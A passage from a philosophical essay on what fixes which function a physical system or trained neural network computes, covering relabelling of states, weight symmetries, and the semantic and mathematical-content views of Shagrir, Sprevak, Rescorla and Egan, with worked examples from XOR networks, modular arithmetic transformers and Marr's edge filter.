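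Nanda and colleagues' network adds modulo 113, not 112, so this relabelling does not apply to it, but another one does. If we relabel each number i as the remainder when 4^i is divided by 227, the network multiplies modulo 227. This reading is less natural because it covers only half of the numbers from 1 to 226, but it is exact for that half.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a transformer of the same design to multiply the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113. Training used 30% of the 12,544 possible pairs, and the network eventually gave the right answer for all the rest. Earlier researchers had found no simple pattern in networks that multiply. Nguyen shows that one appears when the numbers are ordered by their discrete logarithms. The discrete logarithm of a number here is the exponent of 3 that gives that number as the remainder after division by 113. For example, 3^5 is 243,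 which leaves a remainder of 17, so the logarithm of 17 is 5. In this order, 496 of the 512 hidden units in one layer have activations close to a single regular wave, compared with none in the usual order. Nguyen concludes that the network turns multiplication into addition of logarithms and then uses rotations.

The order is a real feature of the network. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for multiplication modulo 97, where ordering the numbers by their logarithms makes the pattern up to 5.9 times as concentrated. The same reordering weakens the pattern in a network that adds, so reordering the numbers does not produce the effect in every network.

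But this evidence establishes only the order of the tokens around the circle. Each step can be read as adding 1 or as multiplying by 3. Nguyen describes the network as converting one operation into the other, which assumes that the tokens stood for 1 to 112 from the start. If the researcher had named the tokens by their logarithms, the training examples would have been the same apart from the names, and there would have been nothing to convert.

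Group theory gives a more neutral description. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its members, subject to a few conditions, including that every combination can be undone. Addition modulo 4 and multiplication of the numbers 1 to 4 modulo 5 are the same group with different names for its members. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studies how networks learn group operations and treats modular addition as one case. If we describe a network as having learned the group whose 112 members form a single cycle, we leave out nothing that the weights determine, but we don't specify whether the network adds or multiplies.

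### Changing the weights instead of the reading

In all these cases the reading changes while the weights stay the same. Researchers also study the opposite case, where changing a network's weights doesn't change its behaviour. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) calls such a change a symmetry. In its strictest form, a symmetry leaves the output the same for every possible input.

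The simplest symmetry is to swap two hidden units along with all their connections. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that this works for any activation function. With ReLU, but not with the sigmoid, we can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's output. If we scale the first hidden unit of the textbook XOR network by 10 in this way, its activations become 0, 10, 10 and 20, and its outgoing weight becomes 0.1. The cuts equivalent to 0.5 and 1.5 are then 5 and 15.

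Theiss and colleagues measure how similar a network's hidden activity is for each pair of inputs. They show that two networks that compute the same function can have almost uncorrelated patterns of similarity, particularly if they have more units than the function requires. Networks that compute different functions can also have very similar patterns. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, likewise made 100 different networks for each of six ways of checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10.

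These results show that different devices can compute the same function. The puzzle about AND and OR is different, because it concerns a single device that can compute many functions, depending on how its states are labelled. A network could have countless symmetries and still have a definite function if something settled the labels. Theiss and colleagues also find that, under certain conditions, choosing the network with the smallest weights leaves only one possible pattern of similarities in its hidden activity, but someone still has to label that activity.

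However, the network has a symmetry that lets us physically change a unit with the same effect as relabelling it. The tanh rule gives activations between −1 and 1, and reversing the sign of the total reverses the sign of the activation. Suppose a unit's total is 1.47, its activation is 0.9, and its outgoing weight is 3, so it contributes 2.7 to the next unit. If we reverse the signs of its incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weight, its activation becomes −0.9 and its contribution is (−0.9) × (−3), which is still 2.7. If we count positive activations as 1, a unit that computed AND now computes NAND, and the rest of the network is unaffected.

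We can compare the two kinds of change using Bland's results. He considers networks of two hidden threshold units and one output unit, and classifies them by the function each unit computes. Of the 2,744 possible combinations, sixteen give XOR. In one, the hidden units compute NAND and OR, and the output unit computes AND. In another, AND replaces NAND, and the output unit's weights are different to compensate. Bland counts these as different solutions, and physically they are, since the altered hidden unit turns on when the original would be off. But we can also turn the first description into the second without changing any weights, by swapping the labels 0 and 1 on the wire from that hidden unit to the output. If we ignore such swaps and the order of the hidden units, only two distinct solutions remain. One has a hidden OR and a hidden AND, like the textbook network. In the other, one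 hidden unit turns on only when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, and the other turns on only when the first is 0 and the second is 1.

### Is a silent unit naturally 0?

A ReLU unit with an activation of zero contributes nothing to any later unit, whatever its outgoing weights are, because any weight times zero is zero. No other activation has this property, so zero activation might be the natural choice to represent logical 0. Wires at 0 and 5 volts seem to lack a comparable property.

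Reading silence as 0 and any positive activation as 1 settles both the grouping and the labels. In the textbook XOR network, this rule makes the first hidden unit OR, the second AND and the output XOR, which is how most people would describe the network. Because the rule applies to every ReLU unit in the same way, it also avoids the clashes between connected gates that arise if a state's role in each gate decides its label.

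The opposite rule is equally consistent, though. If silence is 1 and activity is 0, for the inputs as well, the first hidden unit computes AND, the second computes OR, and the output is XNOR. The physical difference between silence and activity does not determine which rule is right, just as the physical difference between 0 and 5 volts did not determine which voltage was false.

Philosophers of computation have themselves used the opposite label, reading silence as 1. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set the weights of a ReLU network by hand so that it compares two pairs of inputs. For the first pair, one hidden unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). When each input is 0 or 1, both units are silent if the inputs match, and exactly one is active if they differ. Geiger and colleagues assign 1 to the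 case where the two activations are equal, so silence in both units means 1 and the pair computes XNOR. They also read an output of zero as 1. If silence had to mean 0, the same two units would compute XOR.

A unit can also affect a later unit by staying silent. Suppose it feeds into a later ReLU unit through a weight of −1, and the later unit has a bias of 1. The later unit's activation is 1 while the first unit is silent, and drops to 0 if the first unit's activation rises to 1.

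It is also unclear how physical the mark is. A silent neuron in a brain sends no impulses, but most artificial networks are programs running on ordinary chips. The chip stores an activation of zero as a pattern of bits and typically multiplies it by the outgoing weights like any other number. The products are all zero, but that is a fact about the arithmetic, and we can describe the chip as doing this arithmetic only once we have labelled its voltages.

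Even if every activation of zero had to be labelled 0, we still couldn't tell which numbers a group of units stands for. In the rotation network, A has a cosine of 1 and a sine of 0, while B has a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. On the addition reading, A stands for 0, yet one of its two activations is 1. On the multiplication reading, none of the tokens stands for 0.

The rule is even harder to apply to trained networks. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on their comparison task matched the intended algorithm only after they rotated its hidden activity, so that each variable of the algorithm corresponded to a weighted combination of many activations rather than to a single unit. Such a combination can be zero when every unit is active, and it may change little when one unit is silent. Units that follow the sigmoid rule are also never silent.

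Méloux and colleagues also had to label the activations in their trained XOR networks. They gave 1 to the larger ones, by convention.

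## The argument that content decides: Shagrir, Sprevak and Rescorla

Méloux and colleagues' convention gives every unit in their networks a definite function, just as the engineers' convention does for logic gates. Shagrir thinks we can usually do better than a convention. If a circuit's states are about something, he argues, what they are about helps determine which computation the circuit performs. This is the semantic view of computation, which Sprevak also defends with his own arguments. Rescorla rejects it as a general claim, although he thinks content individuates many computations.

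### Shagrir's master argument

Shagrir calls his main case for the semantic view the master argument. Slightly rearranged, it runs as follows.

1. A physical system can implement several automata at the same time.
2. A computational explanation of what the system does in a given context picks out one of them.
3. The facts inside the system do not determine which one.
4. The specific content of the system's states does, at least in part.
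5. So specific content is part of what individuates the system's computation.

A system implements an automaton when its causal structure matches the automaton's rules. For Shagrir, implementation does not involve content. Content matters only when we ask which of the automata a system implements is its computational vehicle, the structure that carries its content. He thinks we cannot answer that without knowing which of the system's states have the same content.

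The argument has become more general over two decades. In 2001 Shagrir applied it only to minds and brains, in a dispute about theories of vision. Tyler Burge held that specific content, such as being about something green, is part of the computational description. Most philosophers replied that the description is purely formal. Shagrir agreed that it is formal, but argued that content still determines which formal structure it has to give. In *Why we view the brain as a computer* (2006), he added that neuroscientists appeal to computation to explain regularities that they state in terms of the information electrical signals carry. In *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018), he answered critics who accept that one system can implement several automata but deny that anything follows about content. In his 2022 book, he extends the argument to physical computers of every kind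 and allows that an explanation may occasionally pick out more than one automaton.

Hardly anyone disputes the premise that one device can implement several automata at once. Shagrir uses gates with three voltage ranges to establish it for small devices. He adds that such gates can be combined, so for any machine made of logic gates, however large, someone could build a device that implements both it and a different machine with just as many gates. He doesn't claim that ordinary devices are like this, and he grants that building one might be expensive and inefficient.

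The premise that an explanation picks out one automaton needs more support. Shagrir adapts an imaginary case from Martin Davies. A component of the human visual system, "visex", works out depth from the slight differences between the two eyes' images. A physical duplicate, "audex", is part of the auditory system of some remote creatures and works out a property of sounds. Davies concluded that the two components compute different things because their contents differ. Egan replied that they compute the same thing because they have the same formal structure. Shagrir thinks Egan is right about the cases she and Davies had in mind, but that both overlooked a case in which visex and audex each implement two structures, S and S′, and vision relies on S and hearing on S′. Vision scientists would then describe visex by S, and scientists who studied the creatures' hearing would describe audex by S′.

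He also compares two people, Mary and Paul. Mary's depth component implements both S and S′, because one of her neurons happens to respond to three ranges of input, while Paul's implements only S. A theory of vision that took account of every implemented structure would have to describe them differently. Since no two brains are physically identical, such a theory might not be able to generalize across people at all.

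The premise about the facts inside the system follows quickly, because if the same voltages or firing rates realize both structures, they can't single out one of them. It is less clear why anything has to. A piece of wood and a piece of metal can have the same temperature, and no further fact has to single out temperature from their other properties. Shagrir replies that classifying things by the automata they implement is like this. He thinks classifying them by what they compute is different, because a device that implements an adder does not count as adding while it is performing some other task.

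Shagrir first defended the remaining premise, that content selects which function the system computes, mainly by elimination. The system's own physical properties have already been ruled out. He also rules out the transducers, the mechanisms that carry signals into and out of the system, because we could replace them with quite different mechanisms that delivered the same information, and the computation would not change. That leaves the features of the environment and the conscious experiences that go with the system's states, which we associate with content. Piccinini thinks this elimination is incomplete because it omits the wide function, the job a circuit does in a larger system, described without saying what its states are about.

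### Content can group states without labelling them

Shagrir also explains how content could select a structure. If a neuron's output is between 0 and 5 millivolts when a green object is present and between 5 and 10 when a red one is, we should divide its outputs at 5 millivolts. If its output were below 2.5 millivolts for one kind of object and above 2.5 for the other, we should divide them at 2.5.

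The computation depends on which outputs go with objects of the same class, a feature that Shagrir calls formal content. If the same outputs went with round and rectangular objects instead of green and red ones, the computation would be the same, because the division would be in the same place. Egan asked him why formal content should count as content at all. He replied that it is a structural feature of the things represented, and that changing what some of the outputs represent would in any case change it.

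This proposal deals with regrouping but not relabelling. The output of his gate is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle range otherwise. If low and middle voltages mean "apple" and high voltages mean "orange", the output means "orange" only if both inputs do. The gate then computes AND if orange counts as 1. If apple counts as 1, it computes OR, because the output means "apple" whenever at least one input does. The contents determine where to divide the voltages but not which side of the division is 1.

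Shagrir's own rule implies that contents of this sort do not determine whether the gate computes AND or OR. Suppose we swap the contents, so that low and middle voltages mean "orange" and high voltages mean "apple". The same voltages still share a content, so by his rule the computation is the same. But if orange always counted as 1, the gate would have changed from AND to OR. So either the specific contents do not determine which voltages count as 1, or the difference between AND and OR is not a difference in computation. The rule achieves more for his other gate, which can compute XOR or OR. It distinguishes XOR and XNOR from OR and AND, but not the two functions within either pair.

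If the voltages represented numbers, those numbers would be the labels. As Shagrir says, the gate computes AND if low and middle voltages stand for zero and high voltages for one. But this content is mathematical, and Egan accepts mathematical content too.

Perhaps contents that can be true or false would fix the function better than apples and oranges do. Suppose one input to Sprevak's gate represents the left door and the other the right door, with a high voltage meaning open and a low voltage meaning closed. A high output means both doors are open, and a low output means at least one is closed. We can say the gate works out whether the left door is open AND the right door is open. We can also say it works out whether the left door is closed OR the right door is closed. Both descriptions respect the contents of all the voltages. Something more, such as an alarm that sounds only when the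 output is high, would have to make the gate a detector of open doors rather than closed ones, and it is not obvious that this would be a fact about content.

### Does choosing an explanation individuate a computation?

Even where content does select an automaton, a critic can reply that the device may perform every computation it implements, and that content may only pick out the one relevant to a particular question. Similarly, a metal bar has both a temperature and a colour, but we mention only its temperature when we explain why it melted some ice.

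In 2001, Shagrir considered a similar objection, that he had confused what a computation is with what interests the people who study it. He replied that scientists can choose whether to study how visex extracts depth, but their choice has no effect on whether it extracts depth. If they do decide to explain this, only one of its structures will serve. This is a good answer to the claim that the selection is arbitrary, but it does not show that the other structures are not also computations. Similarly, the bar's temperature is objectively relevant to the melting of the ice and its colour is not, but its colour is still a property of the bar.

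The comparison between Mary and Paul does not settle the matter either. The critic can say that they share one computation and that Mary also performs another. A theory of vision could then generalize over the shared computation.

In his book, Shagrir tests the critic's view against scientists' actual explanations. Suppose a sensor with three voltage ranges does its job by computing AND. Citing AND helps explain how it does the job, and the same explanation would fit a sensor with only two ranges. Anyone who holds that the sensor's computation is something more basic than AND seems forced to deny that this explanation is computational. Shagrir thinks they would have to deny the same of far too many other explanations. For example, neuroscientists explain how the visual system finds edges by saying that it computes where a certain second derivative of the image crosses zero, and they explain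 the signals that encode eye position by saying that a circuit integrates. Neither explanation depends on whether the cells have some finer structure.

This is a strong reply to a critic who denies that the sensor computes AND. It has less force against a critic who says that the sensor computes both AND and OR, and that only AND explains its sensing. Shagrir himself describes two adding devices as equivalent with respect to performing addition, which fits the second critic's view well. If the second critic is right, content helps to determine which explanation is correct, but it does not follow that content individuates the computation.

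### Sprevak on marbles and electrical signals

Sprevak's 2010 argument starts from different devices that compute the same function, rather than from one device that could compute several. Dewhurst describes and criticizes it in *Rejecting the Received View*. The received view is Sprevak's name for the claim that a physical process is a computation only if it has representational content, which he believes most experts on computation accept.

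He requires only that a state be about something or refer to something, and he wants to avoid the richer kind of content that might require a thinking agent. He takes content to individuate a computation and doesn't suppose that it causes any of the steps.

Sprevak first points to familiar examples of computing with representations. Alan Turing described a clerk who follows rules for turning ink marks into other ink marks, and those marks represent something, as do the signals in an electronic computer. Sprevak admits that these examples are far from conclusive. Dewhurst replies that computers might always have content without needing it to compute.

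Sprevak's main argument concerns two machines. One takes electrical signals as inputs and produces them as outputs, and the other does the same with marbles. The machines can perform the same calculation, but marbles and electrical signals have no relevant physical property in common. According to Sprevak, the machines compute the same function because their inputs and outputs represent the same things.

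Two machines can compute different functions even if their physical tables have the same pattern, so a shared pattern alone can't explain why the machines match. Suppose a marble machine releases a marble if at least one of its two inputs receives one. Its table has the same pattern as the table of Sprevak's gate, with "no marble" in place of 5 volts and "marble" in place of 0 volts. But if 5 volts and a marble both stand for 1, the gate computes AND and the marble machine computes OR. To know whether they compute the same function, we have to compare what a marble stands for with what a voltage stands for.

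Sprevak seems right about that, but the comparison requires only that marbles and voltages stand for truth values or numbers. He notes that his examples are ambiguous between representing abstract numbers and representing something more meaningful, such as text or pictures. If numbers are enough, the argument shows only that mathematical content is needed. That would be awkward, because Egan already says that computing systems represent numbers, and Dewhurst reports that she is the argument's main target.

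In another of Sprevak's examples, two machines differ only in their inputs and outputs. One processes chess moves and the other predicts the stock market. We are inclined to say that they compute different functions, but that they are in some sense equivalent. Sprevak thinks content explains both reactions, because the machines' states represent different things but we could easily interpret them as representing the same things. Dewhurst accepts only the second reaction as a judgement about computation. In Dewhurst's view, the machines perform the same computation if they process their internal states in the same way, and the difference between chess and the stock market lies in how people use them. Under Shagrir's rule, the machines also perform the same computation, provided that the two sets of contents divide their states in the same places.

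Dewhurst also objects that content makes computation depend on observers. He uses Daniel Dennett's example of a vending machine that was made for American quarters but also accepts Panamanian quarter-balboas, which have the same size, shape and weight. Whether one of its internal states represents a quarter or a quarter-balboa depends on factors such as which country the machine is in. Dewhurst concludes that anyone who wants an objective theory of computation should leave content out. Shagrir answers that the semantic view allows a laptop's states to get their content from its designers or users rather than from outside observers. The contents of brain states may not depend on anyone's interpretation.

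### Rescorla's two identical machines

In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, Rescorla (2016) starts from the models that scientists and engineers use. He proposes that a physical system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes the system. A model contains instructions for moving from one state to another, so the system must be able to enter those states and reliably follow the instructions. Whether implementation requires semantic content depends on how the instructions describe the states.

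Rescorla argues that a physical system often needs no semantic content to implement a computational model. One of his models describes an elevator with four buttons and four states, which differ in whether the door is open and which of two floors the elevator is on. In his parable, an architect asks for a machine that implements this model, and an engineer builds a stationary box with a door and a red light. When the architect presses the button to go up, the light goes off. The box's states change in exactly the pattern the model requires, but the box does not implement the model, because it cannot move to the second floor, not because its states lack content. An ordinary elevator does implement the model, though most philosophers would say that its states are not about anything, so Rescorla counts it as a counterexample to the semantic view. Shagrir can respond that a system needs no content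 to implement a model but does need it to count as a computer.

Other models do mention content. Rescorla takes one from a computer science textbook, a register machine that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A register machine is an abstract computer that stores numbers in a few places called registers. This one divides the number in register a by the number in register b and puts the remainder in register t. It then moves the number in b to a and the number in t to b, and repeats these steps until b contains zero. These instructions are about numbers, so Rescorla argues that a physical machine can follow them only if its registers represent numbers.

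He then imagines two physically identical machines, R10 and R13, used by societies that write numbers in base ten and base thirteen respectively. The numeral "115" therefore stands for 115 in R10 and for 169 + 13 + 5 = 187 in R13. If "115" and "20" are in the first two registers, both machines put "15" in the third. This is the correct remainder in R10, because 115 divided by 20 leaves 15. In R13 the same numerals stand for 187, 26 and 18, but 187 divided by 26 leaves 5. Both machines eventually finish with "5", which stands for five in either notation. Five is the greatest common divisor of 115 and 20, but that of 187 and 26 is 1. R10 therefore implements the textbook's model and R13 doesn't, although they are physically identical.

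A critic might say that the instructions are about numerals. "Add 1" would then mean "replace each decimal numeral with the next one", and R10 and R13 would both follow it. Rescorla answers that this changes the model, because "add 1" leaves the notation open while the new instruction specifies one. He sees no good reason to revise computer science this way.

In *Against Structuralist Theories of Computational Implementation* (2013), Rescorla claims that implementation sometimes requires semantic properties that go beyond causal structure. In his later account, representation matters for "some but not all computational models". Shagrir therefore classifies Rescorla's position as neither semantic nor non-semantic. Shagrir adds that Rescorla associates content with cognitive science and its absence with computer science. But the register machine comes from computer science, and Rescorla says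 that the field has many other models like it.

Rescorla's argument differs considerably from Shagrir's. R10 and R13 divide their physical states into the same numerals and differ only in the numbers that the numerals stand for. This is relabelling, whereas Shagrir's rule works only for regrouping. Rescorla also doesn't assume that one computation must be singled out over the others. A single machine can implement several models at once, some of which involve content and some of which don't. He even grants, for the sake of argument, that the states of the logic gates in an elevator's control circuit consist only in how they interact with one another and with the circuit's inputs and outputs. Gate G implements a model in which the output is high when both inputs are high, whatever its voltages represent. It implements a model in which the output is true when both inputs are true only if its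 voltages represent truth values.

The example shows that a machine's mathematical content can depend on something outside it, since the only relevant difference between R10 and R13 is the society around them. It doesn't show that a computation ever needs specific content, because the contents that distinguish the two machines are numbers.

Rescorla (2016), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, similarly argues that we have to correlate a Turing machine's symbols with numbers to say which function on numbers it computes (a Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols). When content does individuate a symbol, part of the content may be enough. Rescorla imagines a mental symbol that, like the word "that", refers to whatever someone is pointing out. This rule could be part of what makes it the symbol it is, even though the particular thing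 it refers to on one occasion is not.

### Which comes first, content or computation?

Many philosophers hope to explain content without presupposing it, and some appeal to computation to do so. On such a theory, a high voltage might mean "true" because of its role in a gate that computes AND. But if the gate computes AND only because high voltages mean "true", the explanation is circular. Piccinini raises this objection to combining the semantic view with computational theories of content.

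Shagrir responds that his argument can't be combined with any theory that defines a state's content entirely by its computational role inside the system. Causal theories are compatible with it, because a neuron can respond reliably to green objects whatever it computes. He also allows a mixed theory, in which causal links between neural states and distant objects help to fix the computational structure, and the links and the structure together fix the content. This avoids the circularity, but the causal links then select the structure before there is content in the full sense. Someone who thinks that computation depends on outside causes but not on content could accept every step.

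In his book, Shagrir says that a theory can appeal to computation and still explain content in non-mental terms, as long as it also explains the contents on which the computation depends. He expects the explanation to differ between systems, with users supplying the contents of a laptop's states, while causes or evolution supply those of a brain's. In each kind of system, though, something other than computational role has to supply at least part of the content.

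In *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo proposes to explain representation by computation. He observes that most theories of representation have neglected what computation might contribute, because philosophers expected representation to explain computation. He endorses Marcin Miłkowski's reversal of Fodor's slogan: no representation without computation. On his account, a mechanism computes because it has the function of processing certain types of state in certain ways. Because this explanation doesn't appeal to content, a theory of representation can use it without circularity. He only outlines such theories, and leaves open whether they would improve existing accounts of content or replace them.

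On this view, the computation that comes first cannot be AND as opposed to OR, because he does not regard the difference between them as computational. A theory of content built on it would therefore start from a structure that fits both functions, and would need something else to explain why a particular voltage means "true". Shagrir replies to Coelho Mollo that this starting point makes two devices computationally different whenever one has an extra range of voltages, even if they perform the same task in the same way. He also doubts that cognitive science needs computation to come first, because many cognitive scientists already describe computation in terms of content.

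### Inputs, outputs and the units in between

Some of a trained network's contents are easy to find. Suppose someone connects the textbook XOR network to two doors, so that an input of 1 means that its door is open and an output of 1 means that exactly one door is open. That person gave the inputs and output these contents, much as users give content to the states of a laptop.

The networks that add or multiply remainders have less content than this. Their tokens stand only for numbers, not for anything in the world, so even their inputs and outputs have only mathematical content. Two physically identical networks could compute different functions, one adding and the other multiplying, because researchers had named their tokens differently, much as R10 and R13 differ because their users have different notations.

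In the door network, nobody has assigned a content to the first hidden unit. Its activation is 0 if both doors are closed, 1 if one is open and 2 if both are. If a state is about whatever reliably goes with it, then an activation of 2 is about both doors being open, which fits reading the unit as AND. By the same rule, a positive activation is about at least one door being open, which fits OR, and the exact activation is about the number of open doors, which fits addition. Each reading has its own matching content, so content in this sense can't determine which function the unit computes.

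When the inputs and outputs fit two automata equally well, Shagrir's rule is to group physical inner states that have the same content and separate those whose contents differ. For the hidden unit, activations of 1 and 2 belong together if both mean "at least one door is open", but not if 1 means "one door is open" and 2 means "two doors are open". To apply the rule, we first have to know how finely to divide the contents, which is no easier than knowing how finely to divide the activations. Shagrir himself objects to a rival account because the arm movements it relies on can be sorted in more than one way.

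Some more selective theories of content hold that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that evolution or learning can give it that function. Training is a form of learning, so perhaps it gives hidden units functions too. But the training program measures errors only in the final output, so any activations that lead to the right output are acceptable, whatever we say they represent.

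We could look instead at how the rest of the network uses the activation. The output is the first hidden unit's activation minus twice the second's. With both doors open, this is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. If the first unit's activation were 1 in this case, as it is when only one door is open, the output would be 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, which is wrong. The network therefore depends on the first unit's activation differing between one open door and two, which is a reason to say that the unit represents the number of open doors. But this uses the unit's role in the network to work out its content, so the argument is circular again if content is supposed to determine which function the unit computes.

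The hidden unit might also have no content. In a note to *In defense of the semantic view of computation*, Shagrir considers systems whose internal states have no content, and says that their computational identity is "truly" indeterminate. The door network could then compute XOR as a whole, even if there were no fact of the matter about whether its first hidden unit computed OR, AND or a sum. Many trained circuits consist entirely of hidden units, and their inputs and outputs are activations that nobody has assigned content to.

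## Egan's account of computation and mathematical content

On Egan's account, a circuit computes a function if its physical states correspond in the right way to the function's inputs and outputs, even if those states are about nothing in the world. If the states do have to be about something in the world, many trained circuits may not compute a definite function, a consequence that Egan's account avoids.

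### Two maps and an adder

Egan's standard example is a device that adds. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2020), she diagrams it with physical states at the bottom, numbers at the top, and vehicles in between. Vehicles are the types into which a theorist sorts the physical states. The grouping, which Egan calls the realization function, maps physical states to vehicles, and the labelling, which she calls the interpretation function, maps vehicles to numbers.

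Suppose the device's output voltage is the sum of its two input voltages, and every 0.2 volts stands for 1. In Egan's example of 2 + 3 = 5, the inputs would then be 0.4 and 0.6 volts, and the output would be 1 volt.

| | First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Vehicles | 0.38 to 0.42 V | 0.58 to 0.62 V | 0.95 to 1.05 V |
| Physical states | 0.41 V | 0.60 V | 1.01 V |

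In the bottom row, two voltages cause a third. The middle row describes the same process more abstractly, since any two voltages in the input ranges would cause a voltage in the output range. In the top row, 5 is the sum of 2 and 3, but 2 and 3 don't cause 5. The device adds if the rows match in this way for every pair of numbers it can handle.

In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), Egan says that the vehicles have their mathematical content essentially. She holds that describing a mechanism as computing a function is the same as treating its inputs and outputs as representing the function's arguments and values. Earlier, in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* (1992), she held that a theory specifies functions mathematically, but she counted the interpretation function as part of how scientists explain the theory to others, even when it assigns numbers to the states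 of an adder. In a footnote to *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999), she grants that naming the mathematical function is already a semantic description. The change matters for gate G. If labels are only a means of explaining the theory, the choice between AND and OR could be too, but if they belong to the theory, it has to include one choice or the other.

### Marr's edge filter

Egan's main scientific example comes from David Marr's *Vision* (1982), which explains how the brain could work out the shapes of objects from the light that reaches the eyes. Early in this process, a filter helps find edges. Its input is the light intensity at each point of the retinal image, and its output shows how that intensity changes across the image.

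The filter blurs the image to reduce noise and then takes a second derivative, which measures how quickly the slope of the intensity changes. A simplified version works on a single row of points. To blur the row, we replace each intensity with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. Then, for each point, we add the two neighbours' blurred values and subtract twice the point's own blurred value.

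| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Blurred | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

At point 4, for example, the blurred value is 2.5 + 5 + 12.5 = 20, and the output is 10 + 40 − 2 × 20 = 10. The output has a zero-crossing (a change of sign), from positive to negative, between points 4 and 5, where the intensity jumps.

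Marr's filter does this in two dimensions. Mathematicians call its function the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The Gaussian is the bell-shaped curve that sets the weights for the blur, and the Laplacian is the two-dimensional version of the second derivative. Both steps can be combined by giving each point at distance r the weight

∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴)(1 − r²/2σ²)e^(−r²/2σ²),

where σ sets the width of the blur. Nearby points have negative weights and points farther than √2σ have positive ones, so the filter compares each point with its surroundings.

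According to Egan, this mathematical description individuates the filter, although there are many informal ways to say what the filter does. She points out that Marr printed the formula above a cross-section of the retina and accepted it as an adequate description of what the retina does, at least from an information-processing point of view. Other readers of Marr, including Tyler Burge, thought he individuated visual processes by what they represent. Egan replies that Marr often described structures by their usual causes in the environment because this made the theory easier to follow.

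### The same filter somewhere else

Egan holds that the filter would still compute the Laplacian of a Gaussian on a planet where light behaved differently or in a brain kept alive in a vat, and so would a copy in an auditory system. For that copy, the intensities in the table could be the loudness of a sound at eight successive moments, and the zero-crossing would mark the moment when the sound suddenly grew louder. The numbers would all be the same, but none of the filter's states would be about light.

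A description that is neutral about the environment can also show what different tasks have in common. Egan's second scientific example is Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's theory of how people reach for things. One step subtracts the hand's position from the target's position. If the hand is at (10, 5) and the target is at (25, 25), the hand has to move by (15, 20). A sailor who knows the positions of the ship and some buried treasure relative to the home port can use the same subtraction to set a course.

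Egan had already argued for this neutrality in *Computation and Content* (1995). She also defends it with visex and audex, physically identical components of a visual and an auditory system. If we swapped them, both creatures would behave as before, so Egan concludes that they are the same computational mechanism. But swapping Rescorla's machines R10 and R13 would make no physical difference either, and he holds that they compute different functions of numbers. The swap shows that specific content can change while the mechanism stays the same, but Egan needs a further reason to say that the mathematical content stays the same too.

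Whether computing the Laplacian of a Gaussian helps an animal see depends on its environment. In ours, sharp changes in intensity that appear at several widths of blur usually come from physical boundaries, such as the edge of an object. Egan includes facts like this in what she calls the theory proper, along with the function, the algorithm and the vehicles. These environmental facts belong to its ecological component, which also covers reliable correlations between internal states and things in the environment, so the theory proper extends beyond the mechanism.

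### Why specific content is a gloss

Vision scientists say that structures in the brain represent edges. Egan doesn't object to this, but she considers it a gloss on the theory.

One of her reasons is that the facts do not single out one content. A frog snaps its tongue at small dark things that move past it, and these are usually flies. The state that triggers the tongue could be about flies, food or small dark moving things. Egan argues that no causal, evolutionary or structural relation decides between these. A scientist studying the frog's place in its habitat might choose "fly", while one studying its visual system might prefer "small dark moving thing".

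Egan (2014) imagines a visual mechanism, Visua, whose states correlate with edges on Earth. On Twin Earth, where light behaves differently, the states of a physical duplicate correlate with shadows, and this helps creatures there to see. A textbook author writes an edition for both planets, which says that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that covers edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall because readers need an appendix to learn how the theory applies to their planet. Egan finds nothing scientifically wrong with "edgedow", but it is less helpful to the readers. She thinks that helpfulness partly determines which content a theorist should assign.

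Egan also wants cognitive science to help explain how brain states can be about anything, and its theories would explain little if they took this for granted. She admits that they still take mathematical content for granted. Johan Heemskerk disputes her treatment of specific content with a case from neuroscience where he argues content is both essential and naturalistic.

Egan thinks the gloss is useful, mainly because it connects the mathematics with the ability that scientists wanted to explain. People ask how we see where things are, not how we compute the Laplacian of a Gaussian, and describing the filter's output as information about edges shows that the theory answers their question. The gloss also makes each stage of a long process easier to follow.

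The gloss also lets us describe mistakes. In poor light, a shadow can have the same effect on the visual system as the edge of an object. If the resulting state means "edge", it misrepresents the shadow, even though the mechanism has computed its usual function correctly.

Finally, a provisional content can stand in for a part of the theory that is not yet worked out. A scientist may suppose that some cells represent edges, then try to find out which cells they are and exactly what they respond to. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that this makes content part of the theory, because scientists identify vehicles by looking for activity that correlates with the supposed content. In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that a correlation with edges helps to determine content but is not itself content. The correlation is part of the theory, but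 the guess about content that led to its discovery need not be. This is a fair reply about discovery, but it makes much of her account depend on distinguishing correlation from content.

### What Egan is a realist about

Egan compares vehicles to genes. Molecular biologists group chemical structures by their power to produce proteins and ignore many of their other properties, but this doesn't make genes any less real. The realization function similarly groups neural states by their role in a cognitive process, and Egan holds that the resulting vehicles are as real as anything else in a well-confirmed scientific theory. They have their causal roles whether or not anyone interprets them.

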